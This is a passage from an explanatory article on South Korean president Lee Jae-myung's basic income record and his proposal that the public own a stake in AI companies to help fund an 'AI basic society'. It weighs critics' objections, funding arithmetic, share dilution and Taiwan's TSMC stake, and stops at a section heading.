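# Lee Jae-myung's "AI basic society" and his proposal for a public stake in AI companies

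## Lee's basic income and basic society agenda before the AI proposal

Lee Jae-myung, a politician of the liberal Democratic Party, has been president of South Korea since June 2025. He grew up in a poor family and, instead of attending middle school, worked in factories in Seongnam, a city near Seoul, where an accident left him with a permanent arm disability. He later became a labour and human rights lawyer. Lee was mayor of Seongnam from 2010 to 2018 and governor of Gyeonggi, the province around Seoul, from 2018 to 2021. He narrowly lost the 2022 presidential election to Yoon Suk Yeol of the conservative People Power Party (PPP), and led the Democratic Party from August 2022 to April 2025, apart from a short break. Throughout his career he argued that the state should guarantee everyone a basic living. His earlier plans relied on public budgets and taxes, but in March 2025 he suggested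 that citizens could own part of a future Korean AI company and pay lower taxes as a result.

A basic income is a regular payment to every person, without a means test or a duty to work. In *About basic income*, the educational charity BIEN also requires that the payment go to individuals rather than households, and that it come in cash so that people can spend it as they like. Lee's schemes have usually met this definition only in part. Most covered a single age group, and they paid in local currency, a kind of voucher that only local shops accept and that eventually expires.

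Lee's wider aim is what he calls a "basic society", in which the community guarantees everyone a basic living through income, services and other support. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Building 'basic society' and restoring democracy* (2025) lists guaranteed income from birth to retirement and more public health care, public housing and transport passes as parts of a basic society.

The AI proposal also uses terms from finance. A dividend is the part of a company's profit that it pays to its shareholders. Lee's first scheme had "dividend" in its name, but the money came from a city budget. A public stake is a block of shares that the state or a public fund holds on behalf of citizens, so that the dividends become public money. A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned fund that invests in shares and other assets, and it could hold such a stake.

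### Youth payments in Seongnam and Gyeonggi

Lee announced the Seongnam Youth Dividend on 1 October 2015. Residents aged 19 to 24 who had lived in the city for at least three years were to receive 250,000 won a quarter, or 1 million won a year. BIEN estimated that paying all of the roughly 70,000 eligible residents would cost more than 60 billion won a year. The city could not afford that, so it began with the 24-year-olds, about 11,300 people. In 2016, the first year, it paid them 500,000 won each, half the planned amount.

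Lee wanted the scheme to give young people more time and money to improve their qualifications. He also wanted the money to end up in local shops, so the city paid it in a form that people could spend only in Seongnam. He thought the national government should take the scheme over, and he proposed raising corporate tax from 22 to 25 percent to help fund it. The conservative government of the day opposed the scheme and asked the Supreme Court to suspend it.

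When Lee first ran for president, in 2017, he proposed a national version. BIEN reported that children, teenagers, people aged 19 to 29 and people over 64 would each have received 1 million won a year, with a further dividend for groups such as farmers, fishermen and people with disabilities. Lee lost the party's nomination to Moon Jae-in.

As governor, Lee extended the Seongnam scheme to all of Gyeonggi. The province's Youth Basic Income, whose launch BIEN announced in *South Korea*, began in April 2019. It paid 24-year-olds 250,000 won a quarter in local currency, whatever their income, assets or employment, if they had lived in the province for three consecutive years or ten in total. The province set aside 150 billion won for 2020, according to Asia Economy's *Lee Jae-myung's 'Youth Basic Income' 150 Billion Won to Be Expedited*, enough for about 150,000 people at the full rate. That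 year Gyeonggi also gave every resident 100,000 won in pandemic relief, as Lee Young-gyu reported in *Lee Jae-myung's 'Basic Income' Expanded*. Gyeonggi has more than 13 million people, so this one-off payment cost roughly 1.3 trillion won, almost nine times the youth scheme's budget for the year.

Lee's successor as governor, Kim Dong-yeon, did not think the youth scheme deserved its name. In Asia Economy's *Kim Dong-yeon "I will prepare improvement measures for Youth Basic Income"*, Kim argued that a basic income has to be unconditional, universal and regular, and that money people get once, at a certain age, is "nothing more than a congratulatory gift". Kim was right by BIEN's definition. The scheme also depended on yearly budget decisions by two levels of government, since the province paid 70 percent of the cost and the city 30 percent. Payments in Seongnam stopped for a time when Gyeonggi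 and Seongnam quarrelled over their shares, according to Asia Economy's *Gyeonggi Province-Seongnam City Conflict Leaves Only 'Basic Income' Unreceived*. Seongnam, where the idea began, later left the programme, Asia Economy reported in *A 24-Year-Old Youth Living in Seongnam and Uijeongbu Will Not Receive*.

### The pledge of 1 million won a year

On 22 July 2021, while seeking the Democratic Party's nomination for the 2022 election, Lee promised a basic income for the whole country. *Lee Jae-myung*, by Koo Chae-eun in Asia Economy, prints the full text of the pledge. By the end of the next five-year presidential term, every citizen would receive 1 million won a year (about $870 at the time), and the roughly 7 million people aged 19 to 29 would receive 2 million won. Payments would start in 2023 with a single instalment of 250,000 won per person and rise to at least four instalments a year,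 all in local currency with an expiry date. The Korea Times' *Gyeonggi governor pledges to distribute universal basic income if elected president* (2021) gives the same amounts and timetable.

Lee's long-term target was much higher, at 500,000 won a month, about what the poorest households received in living support. He said the state could not afford this within one term.

South Korea has about 52 million people, so 1 million won each comes to about 52 trillion won a year. The extra payment for young adults adds 7 trillion, for a total of about 59 trillion. Lee named these sources of money:

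- Spending cuts, changed priorities and the natural growth of the budget: over 25 trillion won a year.
- A gradual reduction of tax exemptions, which cost the state about 60 trillion won a year: over 25 trillion.
- A new tax on all land: about 50 trillion at a rate of 1 percent.
- A new carbon tax: about 30 trillion at 50,000 won per tonne.

The first two measures would have nearly covered the universal payment, though ending a tax exemption also raises taxes for those who had it. Lee expected the two new taxes to fund more than he had pledged, perhaps one and a half times as much. He left the introduction of a general tax earmarked for basic income to the government after his.

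Lee knew that a land tax would be unpopular, so he proposed returning all of the revenue in equal shares. By his figures, each person would receive about 960,000 won. At a tax rate of 1 percent, a person would lose money only if they owned land worth more than about 96 million won, and a family of four only if its land was worth more than about 385 million won. Lee estimated that 80 to 90 percent of citizens would receive more than they paid. That estimate depends on land ownership being concentrated among a few people, and the minority who lost money would still have had good reason to oppose the tax.

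Lee's long-term target of 6 million won a year for each of 52 million people would cost about 312 trillion won. At the rates he named, the four funding sources together would raise only about 130 trillion, and he wanted to spend part of the carbon tax revenue on helping industry adapt. Lee acknowledged that a full basic income would need tax increases, and said people would agree to them only after they had received the smaller payments and found them useful.

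Rivals in both parties attacked the plan, and experts called it populist and warned that it could increase the burden on citizens, as Heo reported in *National Basic Income of 1 Million KRW per Year for All Citizens*. Others complained that it came to only about 80,000 won a month. Lee replied, according to Asia Economy, that a family of four would get about 4 million won a year. The complaints about cost and size were both fair, because paying a whole population is expensive even when each person gets too little to live on, and Lee had no cheap way to increase the payment.

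The promise was still in his programme when Reuters published *Where S.Korea's Democratic Party presidential candidate Lee Jae-myung stands on the issues* (2022) in the week of the election, but by then he was playing it down because of criticism from within his own party and from the PPP.

### From basic income to basic society

In his 2021 campaign, Lee promised "basic housing" and "basic finance", which included loans, alongside basic income, according to Asia Economy's *Lee Jae-myung Advances to Presidential Election*. After his defeat, he grouped these promises under the name "basic society". He probably did so then partly because more than half of his party's lawmakers had opposed writing basic income into the party platform in August 2022.

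On 28 September 2022, in his first parliamentary speech as party leader, Lee made the basic society the party's central goal. He argued that the state should guarantee a basic life "in every area", including housing and welfare. Kim, in *Lee Jae-myung's 'Basic Income' Reintroduced*, noted that Lee had stepped back from a payment to everyone and now talked about partial schemes. One was a payment to residents of Cheongsan, a rural township in Gyeonggi, which was a forerunner of the rural basic income his government later tried out. Another was the "Sunlight Pension" of Sinan, a south-western county that shares solar power profits with its residents. The Sinan scheme was the closest thing to a public stake in Lee's programme at that point, because the money came from a productive asset rather than a new tax.

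The PPP asked about the cost, and one of its lawmakers, Ahn Cheol-soo, said that a basic society "without a funding plan is fiction". Lee pointed out that the first clause of the PPP's own platform mentioned basic income, and that the conservative president Park Geun-hye had once promised a pension to all elderly people. He said less about how to fund it. He told a party meeting that afternoon that politics is about setting out what must be done someday, even if it cannot be done now.

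In February 2023 the party set up a Basic Society Committee with Lee as its chairman. At its first full meeting he gave a broader reason for the policy, which Oh reported in *Anchored Lee Jae-myung's 'Basic Society'*. Lee said the welfare state assumes that nearly everyone can live on wages and that the state need only help those who fall out of work. He thought this assumption belonged to a time when labour did much of the producing, whereas technology now did most of it and wealth would collect in the hands of the few who owned the technology. The committee's senior vice-chairman, Woo Won-shik, promised bills for a windfall tax, a carbon tax and payments to rural areas from renewable energy. Apart from the energy schemes, the committee's list leaned towards taxing owners rather than sharing ownership.

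By May 2024 Lee was calling basic income "an inevitable system in the age of artificial intelligence", according to Kim Seung-jung's *The evolution of the universal basic income*. Two months later, while running for another term as party leader, he said people were entitled to income, housing, healthcare and education, according to Asia Economy's *Lee Jae-myung*.

Universal payments were still expensive. That year the Democratic Party proposed a law to give gift certificates to all citizens. The National Assembly Budget Office estimated that this would cost between 12.8 and 17.9 trillion won, Asia Economy reported in *Government Pursues Tax Cuts for the Wealthy*. The lower figure is close to the 13 trillion won that it would have cost to pay a single instalment of 250,000 won per person, as in Lee's 2021 pledge. Four such instalments every year would need a permanent source of money, and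 the only large ones Lee had named were new taxes and cuts to existing spending and exemptions. A sovereign wealth fund could in principle pay people out of its dividends instead, but it would first need money to buy shares. None of Lee's pledges up to then had relied on such a fund.

### Growth and tax cuts in early 2025

President Yoon declared martial law on 3 December 2024, and the National Assembly impeached him. Lee was the leading contender for the early presidential election that would follow if the Constitutional Court upheld the impeachment. On 23 January 2025 he told reporters that recovery and growth were the most urgent issues and that private companies should lead, with government support. Asked about the basic society, he said that "the process of creating is more important than the issue of sharing", as quoted in Asia Economy's *Lee Jae-myung*. He postponed the idea but did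 not abandon it. In April his campaign went further, and an official confirmed in Asia Economy's *Lee Jae-myung Will Not Pursue Basic Income Pledge* that basic income would not be among his election promises.

Few of his opponents believed the change was sincere. The PPP's chief spokesperson said Lee should prove his sincerity by formally abandoning basic income, basic housing and local currency, according to Asia Economy's *People Power Party*. In The Korea Times' *Opposition leader pivots right in lead-up to possible snap election* (2025), the political commentator Park Sang-byeong described the change as an attempt to win moderate voters and doubted that Lee would keep many of his promises. The two main trade union federations were also unhappy because Lee had said he was open to longer hours for some research staff at chipmakers.

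Lee still wanted the government to spend more. The Korea Times reported in *Main opposition leader proposes political reforms to gain support* (2025) that on 10 February he called for at least 30 trillion won in extra spending to revive the economy, along with training for up to 100,000 AI developers, and that the PPP called his pledges a "blatant scam".

At the same time, he wanted to cut taxes. In November 2024 he had supported abolishing a tax on income from financial investments. He now proposed easing the income tax on wages and raising the inheritance tax deduction from 1 billion to 1.8 billion won, as Asia Economy reported in *Lee Jae-myung Proposes Public Debate on 'Inheritance Tax' to Kwon Seong-dong* (2025). He also favoured a lighter national property tax, though four years earlier he had wanted a new tax on all land in the country.

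Tax revenue had already come in more than 80 trillion won below forecast over two years, which was more than the 2021 pledge would have cost in a year. Critics, including some in Lee's own party, asked where he would find the money. Oh Ki-hyung, who was in charge of the party's inheritance tax reform, said in Asia Economy's *Lee Jae Myung's Tax Cut Policies Falter Amid Lack of Concrete Plans* (2025) that tax cuts without replacement revenue would "come back as a boomerang".

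## Lee's case: AI will shrink the role of work, so the public should own part of it

On 2 March 2025, in a video from the Institute for Democracy, the Democratic Party's think tank, Lee suggested that the public could own part of the companies that profit from AI and that the returns could help pay for a basic society. He gave an example but did not set out a plan. Four days later the party announced a fund to accompany the proposal.

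### The dialogue of 2 March 2025

The video was the first in the series "Everyone's Question Q" on the YouTube channel OPQR. Lee talked with Ha Jung-woo, co-leader of a civic group on science and technology, and Oh Hye-yeon, director of the AI institute at the science university KAIST. Park Tae-woong, head of the think tank's Collective Intelligence Center, moderated. The fullest account in English is Asia Business Daily's *Lee Jae-myung "If a company like Nvidia emerges"*, though it wrongly dates the video to June.

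During the conversation, Lee asked whether enough graphics chips would let Korea match DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose AI had startled the industry that winter. He also complained that researchers lost a lot of time attaching receipts.

His example of public ownership was an imaginary Korean company like Nvidia, the American firm that designs most of the chips used to train AI. Private investors would hold 70 percent of the shares and citizens 30 percent. Lee linked this to lower taxes, but English versions of his words differ on how much lower. In Asia Business Daily, he says that people might not have to rely "so much" on taxes. In The Korea Herald's *Opposition leader's state-owned tech proposal faces reality check*, he asks whether society would "necessarily" have to rely on them. Newspaper columnist Ha's *When Nvidia meets 'K-politicians'* gives the strongest version, a society that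 would "no longer have to rely on taxes". Bizhankook's *Can a 'Korean NVIDIA' National Fund Succeed?* explains that if the investment succeeded, the government could cut taxes by the amount it earned. This more modest version is the easiest to defend because it holds for a return of any size.

The press called the proposal "K-Nvidia". In the reported quotations, Lee spoke of "a company like Nvidia" and also made the broader point that a national fund or the state could hold part of the country's investment in AI. The label drew attention to a single hypothetical company, which was the weakest part of what he said.

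Park Tae-woong brought up the "solar pension", the kind of scheme that Sinan county runs. Lee answered that South Korea spends close to 300 trillion won a year on energy imports, and that citizens could share some of that money if they took part in a switch to solar and wind power. Like a public stake in AI companies, a solar pension would give people income from an asset whether or not they worked. The risks are different, because a solar farm stays where it is and earns a fairly steady income, while a young technology company may fail or move abroad.

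Lee said the community's guarantee should be "a safety mat" rather than a safety net, so that a person who falls does not die. A mat lies under everyone, so the image suits a universal guarantee better than aid for people who qualify. He also wanted every citizen to have free use of generative AI, which produces text and images. By April he had turned this into a campaign promise of a free "Korean version of ChatGPT", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI takes center stage as candidates unveil plans* (2025). His platform by then centred on an "AI basic society", a basic society adapted to AI in which everyone has access to the technology.

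### The steps of the argument

Lee has made his case in pieces, on several occasions. In its strongest form it goes like this:

1. AI will raise productivity enormously.
2. Companies will need fewer people to produce things, so less of the country's income will reach households as wages.
3. The gains will go to whoever owns the technology. Because AI takes huge investment, the owners will be few.
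4. If the public owns a share, everyone can receive part of the gains.
5. That income can help pay for a basic society.

In the March dialogue, Lee expected "tremendous productivity improvements" and said AI could provide the "financial capacity" that a basic society needs. He also thought "the world might have been different" if communities had held some of the past productivity gains. On 22 March, he told the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari that AI required so much investment that large corporations and a few people would probably enjoy the wealth, according to Asia Business Daily's *Lee Jae-myung Met Yuval Harari*. He asked whether the public sector should also invest and share the returns.

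The gains may not stay with the owners. Few companies can afford to build a leading AI model, but competition among them can pass the gains to customers through lower prices. DeepSeek, for example, had just released a strong model that anyone could download. A Korean business could use it and keep the savings without owning any part of DeepSeek.

The argument for a public stake does not depend entirely on job losses, because a successful company can pay its shareholders, including the public, even if everybody still has work. But job losses would make the problem more urgent. If wages shrink, the state collects less tax on them just as more people need support, so it has to get more of its money from profits.

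The state already takes part of every company's profits through corporate tax, so owning shares as well needs a justification. Lee's was that Korea needs to invest in AI, and investors normally get a return. When taxpayers help pay for a company's chips and research, a stake gives them a share of its success on top of the tax it would owe anyway. A stake also avoids the problem with Lee's 2021 land tax, which would have left a minority of landowners worse off. But the public has to pay for the shares, and it loses that money if the company fails.

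A stake in one Korean company would also miss much of what AI earns or saves. If the profits go to a foreign firm, or if a carmaker saves on wages by using robots, shareholders of a Korean AI developer get none of that money. Lee's broader idea of a national fund handles this better than the 70/30 example because a fund can invest in many companies. It could also buy foreign shares, although the fund his party later proposed was for domestic industries.

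### What Lee expects AI to do to jobs

In his National Assembly speech of 10 February 2025, three weeks before the dialogue, Lee combined state support for AI and other growth industries with a proposal for a four-day working week, according to Asia Business Daily's *Recovery and Growth through 'Jalsanism'* (2025). Asia Business Daily's *Democratic Party Proposing '4-Day Workweek'* (2025) reported that Lee's Democratic Party said it wanted both more flexibility and more stability in the labour market, and likened this to the "flexicurity" of President Roh Moo-hyun's government in the 2000s. A shorter week is another way of sharing productivity gains, because workers receive part of them as free time, but it does little for people without a job.

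Discussing the future of work in the March dialogue, Lee said that "we cannot predict how society will change" and asked whether it was right to assume that the current system of mass production would continue.

Lee talked mostly about wealth with Harari, who was in Seoul to promote his book *Nexus*. He feared that a few companies would monopolise what AI produced, and that this would make the world worse. He said he had proposed that a national wealth fund buy substantial shares in AI companies, and that people had called him a communist for it. Harari agreed that the government had to intervene and invest heavily, and said it would have to overcome resistance from large corporations, but he gave no clear opinion on the fund itself. He instead cited child labour in the nineteenth century, saying that sending children to school was better for the economy than sending them to work, but that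 governments had to step in and build the schools. The comparison is a good argument for public education and for regulating companies, but it does not show that the state should own shares in them.

Harari expected AI to keep changing people's jobs. At a press conference two days earlier, he had said that the job market would become "extremely volatile" (Park, 2025, *Historian Yuval Harari warns of paradox of trust behind AI race*). He told Lee that people would have to keep reinventing themselves to find new work, and that governments should provide welfare and retraining. He also wanted governments to regulate algorithms, for example by banning "counterfeit humans", AI systems that pose as people. When Lee asked how to overcome such a concentration of wealth, Harari answered that people needed to trust one another to control AI, and that trust between countries was breaking down.

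As president, Lee spoke about jobs with much more certainty. In January 2026 the carmaker Hyundai Motor presented Atlas, a humanoid robot from its American affiliate Boston Dynamics, and planned to produce up to 30,000 humanoid robots by 2028. Atlas was to start by sorting parts at a Hyundai plant in the US state of Georgia in 2028 and move on to assembly by 2030. The company's union said no robot could enter its factories without an agreement between labour and management.

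Lee responded on 29 January, at a meeting with his aides. According to The Korea Times' *Lee calls on workers to swiftly adapt to 'unavoidable' AI robotics era* (2026), he compared the robots to a "massive wagon" that nobody can stop once it is rolling, and recalled the workers who broke machines when steam engines arrived. He said people had to learn new skills and adjust quickly. Asia Business Daily's *To Hyundai Motor Union Opposing Robots* (2026) reports that he also predicted that AI robots would work around the clock in dark factories, the owners of the means of production would become enormously rich, and "the majority will find it difficult to secure jobs". He asked for a serious discussion of the basic society and said he had warned of all this as mayor of Seongnam, when critics called him a socialist or a communist.

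Lee wanted the country to prepare gradually rather than act at once. But he said jobs were polarising "faster than expected", according to Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Says 'The World Is Coming Anyway'*.

The Metal Workers' Union, to which the Hyundai workers belong, objected to the comparison with machine-breakers. It said management had bypassed the union, which had asked to negotiate under its existing collective agreement because robots would affect safety, working methods and job security. It asked whether the state's role was just to let the cart roll. The objection was fair, because the union was demanding an agreement, not refusing all robots, and Lee himself had described its position as a bargaining tactic. The Hyundai union also warned that replacing workers would upset the balance between consumption and supply. A basic income could ease that problem by giving people without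 wages money to spend.

The next day Lee suggested that people could also adapt by starting new businesses, according to The Korea Times' *Lee pledges to expand support for starting new biz amid AI transition* (2026). He told young entrepreneurs that he understood how frightening it was to hear that robots which "neither eat nor sleep" could take a job someone had relied on for life. The government announced a programme to support 5,000 aspiring entrepreneurs, which is very few if most people will struggle to find work.

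Lee has most consistently predicted that owners will gain a larger share of income and workers will be left with a smaller one. He came closest to predicting mass unemployment in his January remark about "the majority", but he gave no figure or date. He also kept telling people to retrain, which assumes there will be jobs for them to move into. He had already voiced the worry about ownership in 2023, and he was surer of the danger in January 2026 than in March 2025.

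His remedies became less specific over the same period. In January 2026 he wanted as many people as possible to have a chance to take part in production, and the reports of his remarks mention no 30 percent stake. That June he told *The Economist* that returning part of AI's "excess profits", the profits above some normal level, would require a new mechanism such as basic income. His office said he was not referring to any particular company and was describing a task society might face someday. Two days earlier, according to *李대통령, 'AI 초과이익' 분배에 "기본소득 등 새 메커니즘 필요"* (임, 2026), Lee had said at a press conference that if South Korea acted alone, its companies might all leave. This is a serious problem for any plan to claim more of existing companies' profits, but less of one for a fund that buys its shares at the market price, because the other owners lose nothing by the sale.

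In *San Francisco Declaration on Artificial Intelligence*, Lee (2026) told business leaders in July 2026 that Korea was considering "a new model of distribution" and that no country had a complete answer yet. He promised stronger guarantees of basic rights such as education and healthcare, but did not mention a public stake in AI companies.

### The 50 trillion won fund

The most concrete version of the ownership idea was a fund that the Democratic Party announced on 6 March 2025. Jin Sung-joon, who chaired the party's policy committee, said it would have 50 trillion won (about $34 billion). The money would come from the public, companies, the government and pension funds. According to The Korea Herald, the fund would mainly buy shares and bonds of companies in high-tech strategic industries.

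Under Lee's proposal, how much the public gained from an AI company's success would depend on whether the fund bought shares or bonds. If the fund bought new shares, the company could spend the money on chips or factories, and the fund's stake would rise or fall with the company's value. A bond is a loan that the company repays with interest, and the lender gets no more if profits soar. Buying more bonds would make the fund's income safer but reduce the public's gain from a Korean Nvidia.

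Although the fund was large for an industrial policy, it was small for a basic income. Its entire capital was slightly less than the 52 trillion won that one year of the universal payment Lee proposed in 2021 would have cost. If the fund earned 5 percent a year and none of the earnings went to the companies, pension funds and savers who had paid in, it could distribute about 2.5 trillion won a year, or about 48,000 won per person.

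Those contributors would presumably want a return. Ha described a plan to pay individuals and businesses through dividends and tax benefits. If the payments depend on how much each person puts in, the fund is a savings product, and people with no savings get nothing. But Lee's argument requires that everyone receive a share, including people who have lost their wages and have nothing to invest.

It was also unclear how much private money the fund could attract. South Korea already had many policy funds, which combine public and private money to invest in areas that private investors find too risky. Bizhankook found that private investors were losing interest in them. In the main fund for small businesses, the average share contributed by the government and policy institutions rose from 40.5 percent in 2022 to 49.7 percent in 2023, and in some specialised accounts it was above 80 percent.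 The party's planned fund was 27 times as large as the government's yearly budget for policy funds, which was about 1.8 trillion won. Kwon Seong-dong, the PPP's floor leader, said that a fund taking the public's money would need to invest in companies with an extremely high chance of success, and asked who would be responsible if it failed.

The party did not say which company might become the Korean Nvidia or how the public would get 30 percent of it. Lee came closest to an answer on 7 March, when he said that the nation and the public should provide the initial investment in such a company and acquire "a solid stake". Buying that early would be cheapest, but the fund would have to choose the company before anyone knew whether it would succeed. Waiting until a company had proved itself would be safer but much more expensive. The government could also ask for shares in return for subsidies,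 but this would work only with companies that wanted the subsidies enough to give up shares.

It was also unclear what citizens would receive. Lee spoke both of shares belonging to the people and of a stake held by the state or a national fund. If citizens owned shares personally, those who needed cash could sell them, and ownership might become concentrated again. A fund could keep the shares and pay everyone the same dividend, which would come close to a basic income. Lee, however, talked about relying less on taxes. A tax cut gives the most help to those who pay the most tax, so a worker who had lost a job to a robot, and so paid no income tax, would gain little.

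## The case against: socialism, lost investment and the arithmetic of a 30 percent stake

Critics began attacking the K-Nvidia proposal the day after the video came out. Most belonged to the PPP, which was still in government in March 2025, but they also included Lee Jun-seok, a lawmaker from the small conservative New Reform Party. Some called the idea socialist and said it would drive founders away. Others doubted that the state could get and keep 30 percent of such a company, or that the returns could ever replace taxes.

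### Taking shares or buying them

Oh Se-hoon, the PPP mayor of Seoul, asked on 3 March whether Lee's supposed turn to the right was really socialism. He called the idea "self-destructive" and asked which entrepreneur would start a business needing large investments in a country whose government thought this way, according to Asia Economy's *Oh Se-hoon, Lee Jae-myung's 'Equity Sharing Theory' Called "Right-Wing Shift*. Lee Jun-seok pointed out that successful companies already pay corporate tax and asked why any of them would choose Korea if they also had to give 30 percent of their shares to the public, The Korea Herald reported. Han Dong-hoon, a former PPP leader, likened the proposal to nationalisation by South American dictatorships, according to Asia Economy's *Day after day, the ruling party criticizes Lee Jae-myung's K-NVIDIA loan*.

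The worry about lost investment is sound if the state takes its shares without paying. Suppose a start-up costs 100 million won and has a one in ten chance of being worth 1.2 billion won, and is otherwise worthless. On average it is worth 120 million won, so it is a good investment. If the state takes 30 percent of every success for free, the private owners' average falls to 84 million won, less than they paid, so they would do better to keep their money. But if the state pays 30 million won for its 30 percent, the private owners pay only 70 million won for shares worth 84 million on average. Their expected profit is 20 percent, the same as without the state.

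Lee's colleagues said the state would be buying its stake. Lee Eon-ju, a member of the Democratic Party's Supreme Council, said that a state which invests through a sovereign wealth fund normally gets a matching stake. "Are you saying the government should only provide support for free?" she asked in Asia Economy's *Eonju Lee*. Lee Jae-myung replied on 5 March, in Asia Economy's *Lee Jae-myung, Criticizing the Ruling Party's 'K-NVIDIA' Remarks* (2025), that 100,000 graphics chips alone cost about 5 trillion won, that private companies could not carry such investments by themselves, and that Taiwan's government had owned 48 percent of the chipmaker TSMC. Another Democratic lawmaker, Kim Byung-joo, cited the Korean steelmaker Posco and strategic investments by the United States and Saudi Arabia as further examples.

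So the two sides were mostly arguing about different acts. Lee's words of 2 March fit a purchase better. Just before giving his example, he said "We need to invest in AI", according to Asia Business Daily. Ha quotes him as imagining a company "newly established in Korea". He does not say in either version that an existing company should hand over shares. But he did not say who would pay for the 30 percent, or when, and shares that belong to "the people" can easily sound like a giveaway. Critics no longer had that excuse for misreading him after 7 March, when he said the public should provide the initial investment.

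Some in the PPP objected to a purchase as well. According to Asia Economy, the party said that "dividing up ownership from the start" was itself a socialist approach. The same objection would apply to the venture capital funds through which the government already backs young companies. No law stops the government from investing in private firms directly, though The Korea Herald notes that it has largely avoided doing so in recent years.

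Even a state that pays a fair price for its shares can use them to interfere in a company. A government with 30 percent of an AI company could press it to keep a plant open or hire a political ally. The South Korean government sold its last shares in Posco in 2000, but it still has influence there because the National Pension Service is the largest shareholder of Posco Holdings. Founders might reasonably want a limit on the state's voting rights before accepting its money, but the replies that the Korean papers reported did not offer one.

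The idea later gained support in the United States, which few people would call socialist. In June 2026 President Donald Trump said that a public stake in the big AI companies "would be a beautiful thing", according to Axios' *Trump*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been promoting a similar idea to the administration, and people in the industry had talked of stakes of 1 to 5 percent. Trump had voluntary stakes in mind. Senator Bernie Sanders, a democratic socialist, wanted a one-time 50 percent tax, payable in shares, as Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* explains. Public ownership of shares is therefore not enough to make a policy socialist, and how the state gets them matters more. Trump's interest is little evidence on whether 30 percent is a sensible amount, and his adviser David Sacks had warned against government stakes in large AI companies.

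### Finding the company and keeping the stake

Ahn Cheol-soo, a PPP lawmaker and former software entrepreneur, doubted that the state could acquire such a stake at all. In Asia Economy's *Ahn Cheol-soo on Lee Jae-myung's remarks*, he said that Nvidia started out making graphics chips and became the world's top company only when people began to use them for AI, which nobody could have known at the start. Yoo Seung-min, a former PPP lawmaker, compared Lee's "if a company like Nvidia emerges" to saying "I have a magic wand". Kim Dong-yeon, the Democratic governor of Gyeonggi, complained that his own party was "bringing out the spoons before the meal is even cooked".

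A fund could buy into many start-ups and let one success pay for the failures, as venture capitalists do, so it would not have to pick the winner in advance. Kwon Seong-dong, the PPP floor leader, thought a public fund would struggle to invest that early, and preferred to let companies invest for themselves. His party wanted the state to pay for power grids and graphics chips instead.

Direct state investment also had supporters outside politics. In December 2024 the National Academy of Engineering of Korea had proposed a specific project, a government-backed chip factory modelled on TSMC that would cost about 20 trillion won.

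The state could not afford to wait until a company had succeeded before buying a 30 percent stake. In March 2025 Nvidia was worth about $3 trillion, so 30 percent of it would have cost $900 billion, or roughly 1,310 trillion won. That is almost four times South Korea's tax revenue for 2024. Ahn, who rounded the stake up to a third, put the cost at 1,450 trillion won and noted that this was more than the National Pension Service owned. He was right that the state could not borrow that much.

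The state would have to buy early, then, and its percentage would shrink as the company grew. Young companies usually raise money by issuing new shares to new investors. The old owners keep all their shares but own a smaller part of the company, which is called dilution. If the state buys nothing more, its stake after several rounds is:

final stake = first stake × (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) × … × (1 − dₙ)

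Here d₁ is the fraction of the company that the new investors own after the first round, d₂ the fraction that the next investors own after the second, and so on. If the state starts with 30 percent and new investors get 15 percent of the company in each round, the state has 25.5 percent after one round, 21.7 after two, 18.4 after three and 15.7 after four. To still have 30 percent after four rounds, it would have to start with about 57 percent, which would give it control of the company from the start.

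The other way to keep 30 percent is to buy 30 percent of the new shares in every round. If the company raises 10 trillion won in total, the state has to invest 3 trillion. Lee Jun-seok thought all this made a 30 percent stake unrealistic. He pointed out that the stake of Nvidia's founder, Jensen Huang, had fallen from 20 percent early on to about 3.5 percent. A 30 percent stake that shrank in the same proportion would end at about 5 percent.

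Dilution does not in itself make the state poorer, though. If a company worth 85 billion won raises another 15 billion at a fair price, it is then worth 100 billion. The state's stake falls from 30 percent to 25.5 percent but is still worth 25.5 billion won. The objection is strong against a promise that citizens will always own 30 percent, but much weaker against buying shares early.

### How Taiwan's stake in TSMC shrank

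TSMC supports the objection less than it seems to. Taiwan's government owned 48 percent of the company at the start and owns about 6.4 percent now. The Korea Herald attributes the fall to dilution, but a history compiled by Taiwan FactCheck Center shows that the government sold much of its stake.

| Time | State fund's stake | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 48.3% | The fund paid $70 million of the $145 million starting capital |
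| After the deal with Philips | 26.9% | The fund sold shares to the Dutch company Philips, another founding investor |
| 1997 | About 20% | TSMC issued new shares, including to its staff |
| 2005 | 6.39% | The fund sold shares on the American market |
| December 2025 | 6.38% | The fund had stopped selling |

The last figure comes from TSMC itself. If the first drop and the drop after 1997 came entirely from sales, the state sold about 35 of the 42 percentage points it lost, or five sixths. That share is probably too high. Philips's stake rose by only about 12 points, from 27.6 to 40 percent, so its purchases may not explain the whole first drop. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, also gives the fund's stake after the deal as 30.8 percent rather than 26.9, which would make that drop smaller. The fact-checkers put the fund's stake at 16 percent when the American sales began, which suggests that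 dilution continued after 1997. On a more cautious count of 12 points for Philips and 10 for the American sales, the state's own decisions still account for just over half of the fall.

TSMC's American share offerings from 2001 to 2003 did not dilute other shareholders, because the company issued no new shares and lists those sold as coming from "selling shareholders", meaning existing owners. Taiwan's government needed the money, and Taipei Times (2004) reported that it was selling assets to help cover a record budget deficit. Taipei Times (2006) reported that the government was planning another sale of TSMC shares for the following year's budget, but that sale never took place. Chang had asked the government in 2005 to stop selling, because he thought TSMC needed a large shareholder to protect it from a takeover.

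Chang's request counts against the claim that a state stake drives entrepreneurs away, since the founder wanted the state to stay. Taiwan also did very well out of its investment. The fund's holding grew from 66.5 million shares to 1.65 billion even as its percentage fell, according to its statement on the governing party's website (DPP, *關於護國神山,你該知道的事*, 2023). By the end of 2024, Taiwan's treasury had put about NT$31 billion into the fund and received NT$336 billion back, according to the National Development Fund's *2024 Annual Report*. The fund was then worth another NT$2.1 trillion. These totals cover all its investments, but TSMC is by far the most successful of them.

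TSMC's history therefore supports Lee's view that a state can buy into a chip company at its founding and profit from it, but not the case for a permanent 30 percent stake. A government short of money will be tempted to sell, and each sale leaves less for later citizens. When Taiwan's government included another sale in its 2013 budget, legislators removed it, arguing that the government should not sell shares in a company that paid a steady dividend.

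Posco is a weaker precedent for what Lee had in mind. It shows that the Korean state can build a successful company, but it never gave every citizen a regular income. The state set it up in 1968 with money that Japan had paid under the 1965 treaty, and later sold it off. Ahn noted that when Posco and the state electricity company offered shares to the public, citizens had to buy them.

### Whether the stake could replace taxes

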